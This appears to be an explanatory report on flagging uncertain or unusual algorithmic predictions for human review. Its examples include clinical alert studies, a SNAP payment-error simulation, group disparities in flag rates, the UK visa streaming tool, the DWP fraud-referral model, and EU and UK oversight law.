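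The physicians also disagreed about which alerts were useful. Pairs of physicians agreed on 59% to 80% of the alerts they both read, compared with about half if they had guessed. The alerts' apparent precision therefore depends partly on who judges them.

Hauskrecht and colleagues compare their results favorably with the high override rates for drug alerts, assuming that clinicians mainly override false alerts. The comparison favors the new alerts because a panel that reads charts for a study has time to consider each one. Busy clinicians also dismiss some good alerts, as the 60% figure for appropriate overrides suggests. The researchers acknowledge that their study could not measure fatigue or interruptions.

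Later work in intensive care gave similar results. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2016), in *Outlier-based detection of unusual patient-management actions*, report that clinicians judged 44% to 71% of alerts correct, and that this share was higher when the software raised fewer alerts. *Data driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU* reports that 52% were correct and estimates 0.55 to 0.95 alerts per patient per day. At those rates, a unit with 20 patients would get 11 to 19 alerts a day, and about half would be wrong.

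#### Prescriptions outside intensive care

Schiff, Volk and colleagues (2017), in *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, tested the commercial software MedAware on five years of records from 747,985 outpatients. MedAware produced 15,693 alerts, or about two for every 100 patients. The researchers checked 300 of them against the patients' charts. According to *Better medicine through machine learning*, about three-quarters were valid, and 75% of the valid ones were clinically useful. About 56% of the checked alerts were therefore useful, close to the figure for the heart-surgery patients.

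*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes two further tests of MedAware. MedAware produced 10,668 alerts at two medical centers in Boston, and reviewers found 79.7% of a random sample clinically valid. The hospitals' existing software would not have raised 68.2% of the alerts.

At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, the MedAware software raised close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules. Its alerts were reportedly five times more relevant and led to more than eight times as many changes in prescriptions. The last figure is probably a rate per alert. If so, the older rules would have prompted about 12 times as many changes in total, while interrupting clinicians almost 100 times as often. A hospital that replaced its old rules because of their low precision could lose many useful corrections.

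#### What would have happened without the alert

Even a correct alert may add nothing, since a clinician who forgot to order potassium in the morning may notice by noon without it. Reviewers who judge alerts from charts can't tell how often this happens, because that requires a comparison with similar alerts that were not shown to anyone.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Real-time NOMA Evaluation* describes a trial of software that looks for unusual treatment decisions in Pittsburgh intensive-care units as they happen. An intensive-care clinician checks each alert against the patient's record. During some periods, the clinician contacts the treating team about alerts that seem relevant, and the team decides what to do; during others, the team is not told. The main outcome is how often clinicians take the relevant action in each type of period.

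According to the trial registration for Syfrah (2025), clinicians check about 30 alerts per unit per day and pass on about five. The trial began in June 2025, and its organizers planned to follow patients until June 2027.

Screening alerts this way protects the treating team from false ones but moves the work to someone else. At ten minutes each, 30 alerts a day would take five hours. When pharmacists screened drug alerts in a similar way, they passed on about a fifth. Of those, 71% proved clinically relevant, compared with 14% of all alerts. The 14% appears to come from multiplying the other two figures, which assumes that none of the alerts the pharmacists discarded were relevant.

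### The cases without a flag

Software can mark suspicious spots on a mammogram for a radiologist to examine. Suppose it marks a harmless spot but not a cancer elsewhere in the image. A radiologist who would have found the cancer without the software may correctly dismiss the marked spot and then miss the cancer, because the lack of a mark gave false reassurance and made the review less careful.

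Reviewers may respond the same way to whole cases. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent less time on statements when the AI was confident, and the absence of a flag can give a similar signal. A measure that applies only to some cases can also change how people handle the other cases, as the extra click did in the multiple-choice experiment.

In the invented example, suppose 300 of the 9,000 unflagged predictions are wrong. Reviewers who have never had flags correct 40% of these errors and overturn 1% of the right predictions. They therefore correct 120 errors and introduce 87, a net gain of 33 right decisions. If the flags led them to stop checking unflagged cases altogether, they would lose that gain, which is larger than the 25 right decisions that the flags added.

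Paying less attention to unflagged cases does limited harm because reviewers also make fewer mistaken overrides. It does harm only where reviewers were correcting more errors than they introduced. If they had been overturning 2% of the correct predictions, they would have introduced 174 errors while correcting 120, and leaving the unflagged cases alone would have improved their decisions.

A trial could easily miss the effect. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a 0.28-point fall in accuracy would take about 61,000 unflagged decisions per group in this example, even if every decision were independent. Looking only at wrong predictions is much easier. If mistaken overrides don't change, losing 25 corrections lowers the correction rate from 40% to about 32%, and detecting that would take about 515 decisions on wrong, unflagged predictions per group. Researchers could find such predictions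 in closed cases, then compare reviewers who have flags on other cases with reviewers who have never had any.

A working service also needs a way to find errors in cases it did not flag. If it checks only flagged cases, it can measure what share of its flags are correct but not how many errors it misses. Checking a random sample of all cases avoids this problem, and the American food-assistance program already does so.

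### Flags and risk scores in food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households buy food. States decide who qualifies and how much each household receives. Every month, state auditors check a random sample of cases in depth, including new interviews with the households. From October 2027, a state will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if its overpayments and underpayments together reach 6% of the total it pays out.

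States can catch some errors by having an experienced worker check a case before the first payment, but they don't have enough staff to check every case. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses the audit data to simulate different ways of allocating the reviewers' limited time. As with the drug alerts, the reviewers are checking a person's decision.

One option is a risk score, which estimates how likely each case is to contain an error. Reviewers start with the riskiest cases and search them for mistakes. Another is AI flags that point to specific problems, such as wages that don't match a pay stub. The third combines the two. Reviewers check all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk.

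Chohlas-Wood assumes that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, and that an ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. Chohlas-Wood also assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and that 80% of its flags are real. Nobody has yet shown that AI can find SNAP errors this reliably.

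#### What the simulation found

Twenty-seven jurisdictions started at or above the 6% limit. Combining risk scores with AI flags brought 26 of them below it, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. In the typical jurisdiction where both the combination and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone took about seven times as much staff time.

AI flags alone fail in some states because the AI can't flag what appears in none of the documents, such as a second job the applicant never reported. Professor X's unrecorded broken leg poses the same problem. In California, reviewing only the flagged cases quickly brought errors below the limit, but in Massachusetts reviewers ran out of flags while errors were still above it. An ordinary search can find some unreported income, so the risk scores remain useful.

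The assumptions largely determine how much time flags save. They imply that 80% of flags are real and that reviewers fix 80% of those, so reviewers correct 64 errors per 100 flags, or one for every 7.8 minutes of work. An ordinary check would take 20 minutes per corrected error even if every part of every case contained an error, and 200 minutes if one part in ten did. Under these assumptions, flags are bound to be the faster way to correct the errors that the AI can detect.

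The table shows how the cost comparison changes with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Median cost of risk scores alone, relative to the combination |
|---|---|
| Main assumptions | About 7 times |
| Checking a flag takes 10 minutes instead of 5 | 4.2 times |
| An ordinary check takes 5 minutes instead of 10 | 3.5 times |
| The risk model knows exactly which cases contain errors | 3.0 times |
| An ordinary check succeeds 80% of the time instead of 50% | 2.8 times |

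Real checks may be even faster. Chohlas-Wood cites a state where experienced workers checked both earned and unearned income in less than five minutes, compared with 20 minutes in the simulation. If the ratio kept falling in proportion to the time per check, the combination's advantage would shrink to less than two to one. But quicker checks might find fewer errors, and the comparison leaves out the cost of building either system.

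#### When a flag ends the search

In the combined approach, reviewers check only the flagged items in a flagged case. If wages are flagged but housing costs are not, an error in housing costs can therefore go uncorrected. Similarly, a mark on a mammogram might draw attention away from a cancer elsewhere in the image. Reviewers in the simulation skip unflagged items because they follow a rule, whereas real reviewers may skip them out of false reassurance.

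The rule makes a difference in Washington, D.C., which had to eliminate about 57% of its payment errors by value to get below the limit. The combined approach eliminated only 55%. When Chohlas-Wood let reviewers also search the unflagged parts of flagged cases and work through all cases in order of risk, D.C. got below the limit too. But this usually cost more elsewhere, because reviewers spent time on long searches before they had checked all the flags.

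It also matters whether reviewers correct the flagged errors they check. If the AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors, the combined approach would bring 25 jurisdictions below the limit. If the AI flagged 80% but reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors they checked, it would bring 24 below the limit. Errors that reviewers fail to fix are not checked again, while the later search can still find errors in cases with no flags.

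Chohlas-Wood kept flag precision at 80% in every scenario, well above the roughly 55% of useful alerts in the heart-surgery and outpatient studies. At 50% precision, correcting each error would take 12.5 minutes instead of 7.8, and at 10% it would take more than an hour. The simulation also assumes that a false flag only takes up five minutes of a reviewer's time. Real reviewers would sometimes change a correct payment because of a false flag, and they would have more chances to do so as precision fell.

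## Who gets flagged, and what follows for them

A false flag takes up a reviewer's time and can also harm the person flagged, who may wait longer for a loan or a visa. The person may also be refused if the reviewer mistakes doubt about the prediction for doubt about the applicant. These harms can fall more heavily on some groups than on others, even if the flagging rule ignores group membership.

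### Why a neutral rule flags some groups more

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers from one group and 50 from another. The groups have different kinds of credit history, so an applicant's closest matches usually come from the same group. If each group's records cover an equally wide range of some feature, the gaps between neighboring records are about 20 times as wide in the smaller group. New applicants from that group will tend to be farther from their closest match, so a nearest-neighbor rule will flag a larger share of them.

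*Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes a similar effect in photographs of faces. The model learns to compress the images and treats those it compresses badly as outliers. African Americans made up under 15% of the images but accounted for many of the outliers. The researchers suggest that the model used its limited capacity on features that more people share. They also suggest that some groups stood out for irrelevant reasons, such as wearing many styles of hat.

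More data won't always solve the problem. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) distinguishes small groups from groups whose measurements contain more errors. If the lender's records for the smaller group are patchy, adding 950 more would narrow the gaps but not remove the errors.

Who gets a low-confidence flag is harder to predict. A model with few examples from a group may be unable to tell its members apart, and may therefore give them all roughly the group's average risk. Whether that triggers a flag depends on how common the outcome is in the group. The table uses invented predictions and the earlier entropy threshold of 0.9 bits, which flags any predicted risk between about 32% and 68%.

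| Outcome and its overall rate | Predictions for the larger group | Predictions for the smaller group | Share flagged, larger and smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, 50% | Half at 20%, half at 80% | Everyone at 50% | 0% and 100% |
| Loan default, 10% | One in eight at 45%, the rest at 5% | Everyone at 10% | 12.5% and 0% |

In the second row, the smaller group gets no flags even though the model can't distinguish that group's good borrowers from its bad ones. An organization therefore has to measure flag rates by group.

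*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that withholding uncertain predictions can also widen gaps in accuracy between groups. Suppose a model is right for 90 of 100 people in one group, and eight of its ten errors are among 20 uncertain predictions. Withholding those 20 raises accuracy on the rest to 97.5%. In another group, the model is right for 70 of 100 people, but only ten of its 30 errors are among 40 uncertain predictions. Withholding those 40 lowers accuracy on the rest to about 67%. The gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to about 31.

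### Four outcomes of an uncertain prediction

Sargeant and colleagues consider what a yellow warning on uncertain predictions might do in two hypothetical systems. One predicts whether a loan applicant will default, and the other whether a convicted person will reoffend. Each prediction is either high or low risk, and in both cases the human can decide for or against the person.

| Uncertain prediction | Human decision | Result | Main danger |
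|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Agrees | Loan denied or strict sentence | The reviewer disregards the warning and repeats the model's error |
| Low risk | Overrides | Loan denied or strict sentence | The reviewer takes uncertainty as a reason to be harsh |
| Low risk | Agrees | Loan granted or light sentence | The reviewer hasn't checked, and the borrower may later default |
| High risk | Overrides | Loan granted or light sentence | The reviewer may be wrong that the model has misjudged the person |

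Sargeant and colleagues are most concerned about the second row, because the person would have been better off if the reviewer had followed the model. Suppose 100 defendants get an uncertain low-risk prediction that is right for 60 of them. A judge who treats the warning as a sign of danger and sentences all 100 strictly will be too harsh with those 60.

Flagging can harm one group more than another even if reviewers treat every flagged person alike. Suppose a flag raises anyone's chance of an unfavorable decision by ten percentage points. If the system flags 30% of one group and 10% of another, the rate of unfavorable decisions rises by three points in the first group and one point in the second. Prejudice among reviewers could widen that difference.

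The fourth row is the most promising for people whom the training data represent poorly, since a reviewer may have information about them that the model lacks. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that this happens often. They cite evidence that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favor people who are already advantaged. But that evidence comes from the study of bail judges described earlier, so it is weaker evidence about lenders than they suggest.

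In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score at sentencing but required five written warnings with every report. One was that studies had raised concerns about whether the tool disproportionately classified minority offenders as high risk. Sargeant and colleagues compare this to their yellow warning. However, because the same warnings accompany every score, they can't help a judge decide which scores to doubt.

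### Why they prefer a warning to withholding

The UK's Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Sargeant and colleagues think using an uncertainty threshold to flag cases is unlikely to count as direct discrimination, because uncertainty has many causes and is not a close stand-in for any one characteristic.

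Indirect discrimination is the greater risk. It occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organization can't justify the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Reducing mistakes is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would probably be about whether the organization had a less harmful way to reduce them.

Withholding uncertain predictions creates two processes. Most applicants get a decision informed by a prediction, while the rest depend on an unaided loan officer. They may wait longer, and their answer may vary from one officer to another. The lender would have to explain why it didn't recalibrate the model, set different thresholds for different groups or show the prediction with a warning. A warning keeps everyone in the same process and preserves the prediction, so Sargeant and colleagues consider it easier to justify. It could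 still be unlawful if it led reviewers to override predictions in a biased way.

Their argument is about legal risk, and they leave open whether warnings improve decisions. They also count losing a prediction as a disadvantage, but the clinicians' survey suggests that losing a wrong one can help.

Public bodies have a further duty to consider equality before and while using a system. In a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The finding did not require proof that the software was biased. A public body that adopts a flagging rule without examining its effect on different groups could face a similar challenge.

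### When the flag marks a suspect

Two British systems show what extra scrutiny can involve. They flagged people whom software rated as likely to break the rules, rather than predictions that were likely to be wrong, so they are poor evidence of how reviewers respond to a warning about a model. But they show what can happen if reviewers treat such a warning as a sign of risk.

#### Visa applications

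From 2015 to 2020, the Home Office, which runs Britain's immigration system, used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications Green, Amber or Red for risk. Officers saw the rating and decided each application. Amber and Red applications called for extra checks, such as verifying documents, calling employers or interviewing sponsors.

*An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, 2017) gives figures for the Croydon office's visit visa applications from January and February 2017.

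| Rating | Target decisions per officer per day | Applications | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 13,560 | 3.6% |
| Amber | 35 | 3,662 | 18.9% |
| Red | 25 | 6,421 | 51.4% |

In a seven-hour day, these targets allow about six minutes for a Green application and 17 for a Red one. The refusal rates don't show that the color caused refusals, because Red applications should have been weaker to begin with. Among people applying to settle in the UK, officers approved 72% of Red applications and only 62.5% of Amber ones, so they did not simply follow the ratings.

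But the office made it easier to agree with the color rating than to disagree. Managers had to review refusals of cases rated Green and approvals of cases rated Red, while decisions that matched the rating needed no special review. The inspectors warned of confirmation bias, in which officers look for evidence that fits the rating and discount evidence against it. When inspectors disputed some decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify those decisions.

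The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a digital rights group, challenged the tool in court in 2020. They argued that its use of nationality was racial discrimination and that it contained feedback loops. Suppose 10% of applicants from each of two countries break the rules, and officers catch 20% of rule-breakers with a quick check and 80% with a thorough one. If applicants from one country get quick checks and those from the other get thorough ones, officers will record violations for 2% of the first group and 8% of the second. A tool that learns from those records will rate the second country as four times as risky, although the true rates are equal.

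No court ruled on these claims. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020), government lawyers wrote on August 3, 2020, that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, but denied that the tool was discriminatory.

The first replacement sorted applications by four facts, such as recent travel and the cost of the trip relative to income. A list of nationalities returned in October 2021, under a provision that lets ministers authorize closer scrutiny by nationality. The software now labels applications "complex" or "non-complex". In *An inspection of visit visa operations* (2023), the Chief Inspector found that this system appeared to comply with equality law and that officers generally decided applications on their merits, though complex ones took longer. In 2025, *An inspection of overstayers*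 added that the label still affects how closely officers examine an application, and that secrecy about the profiles behind the label makes some mistrust inevitable.

#### Advances on benefits

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to pick out requests with a high risk of fraud and refers them to an employee, who approves or declines each one. Unlike the visa officers, this employee sees no risk rating. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of how the system works, DWP doesn't tell the employee that the model made the referral, and it mixes in control cases to reduce bias.

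DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a separate fairness assessment, compares referral rates between groups for the year to March 2025. A figure of 2 means that people in a group were twice as likely to be referred as people in the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of a referral | Likelihood that a referral ends in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
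| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The last column compares flag precision, assuming a refusal means the flag was right. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and a smaller share of the older group's referrals ended in refusal, so the older group was at least 2.8 times as likely to be checked and then approved. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as precise as those of UK nationals, but non-UK nationals were at least 2.27 times as likely to have a request checked and then approved.

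The figure for people aged 66 and over is based on only 0.1% of the data. People in this group are unusual cases because they can usually claim only through a younger partner or after moving from an older benefit, but DWP doesn't say whether that is why the model referred them. The ratio of 49 implies that the model referred at most about 2% of requests from people aged 35 to 44, since no group's referral rate can exceed 100%.

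A refusal isn't proof of fraud. If employees were more suspicious of foreign applicants, they would refuse more of them, and the model's referrals would look more accurate than they were. Hiding the risk rating doesn't prevent this, because the applicant's details are still in the file.

For requests that employees approved, the median delay was one day, while requests that no fraud control picked out were typically paid the same day. Some people could have waited much longer than the median. In a letter to Parliament, Schofield (2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*) reported that employees had refused about 7,000 of the model's referrals over three years, directly saving less than £5 million. DWP hasn't published how many people it checked to find those 7,000.

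Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal analysis from February 2024 that found differences in both referrals and outcomes for every characteristic it examined. DWP concluded that concerns about discrimination were minimal but said it would retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality. It also said that nationality is not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act's definition of race includes nationality.

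The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, also looked into the model. According to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA decided to take no further action after seeing classified information from DWP indicating that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That rules out direct use of nationality as a cause of the higher referral rate for non-UK nationals, but the model could still produce the same difference from other facts that tend to vary with nationality.

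### What people may lose without a flag

An organization could equalize these rates by removing flags from the group that gets the most. If the flags mark doubtful predictions, removing them could harm the people the organization means to protect. Suppose a lender's model wrongly predicts that 20 applicants from a small group will default. If a flag raises the correction rate from 40% to 60%, as in the earlier example, reviewers would approve 12 of them with flags and eight without. Without the flags, four more people would be denied loans they would have repaid.

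Closer review can only help an applicant whose prediction is unfavorable, apart from any delay, and can only hurt one whose prediction is favorable. A lender worried about unfair refusals could therefore flag only doubtful predictions of default, though it would make more bad loans if reviewers approved the wrong people.

This argument doesn't apply to fraud flags. A person whose benefit request isn't flagged usually gets the money the same day, so a referral only exposes them to a possible delay or refusal. Only the savings to everyone else can justify these flags.

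### What the law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

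Neither article requires flagging doubtful cases or reviewing every case afresh. But a system could fail to meet Article 14 if it gave reviewers no way to recognize unreliable output or no practical way to reverse it.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, public benefits and visa decisions. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

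The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened British law on automated decisions. Sargeant and colleagues explain that it generally permits important decisions without human involvement unless they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. An organization that makes such a decision must tell the people affected and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene.

Those safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. A lender can therefore avoid them by adding a reviewer, and a yellow warning would help it argue that the reviewer's role was meaningful. The Act lets the government define what counts as meaningful involvement, but Sargeant and colleagues consider the boundary unsettled. If the reviewer approves whatever appears on the screen, applicants could lose the safeguards without getting a real review.

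The Equality Act applies either way, so a lender that adds a reviewer to satisfy data protection law remains responsible if the reviewer's overrides put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording the model's uncertainty, whether a warning appeared, and whether the reviewer agreed and why. An organization that also has information about group membership could use these records to check whether warnings lead reviewers to overturn favorable predictions more often for some groups than others.
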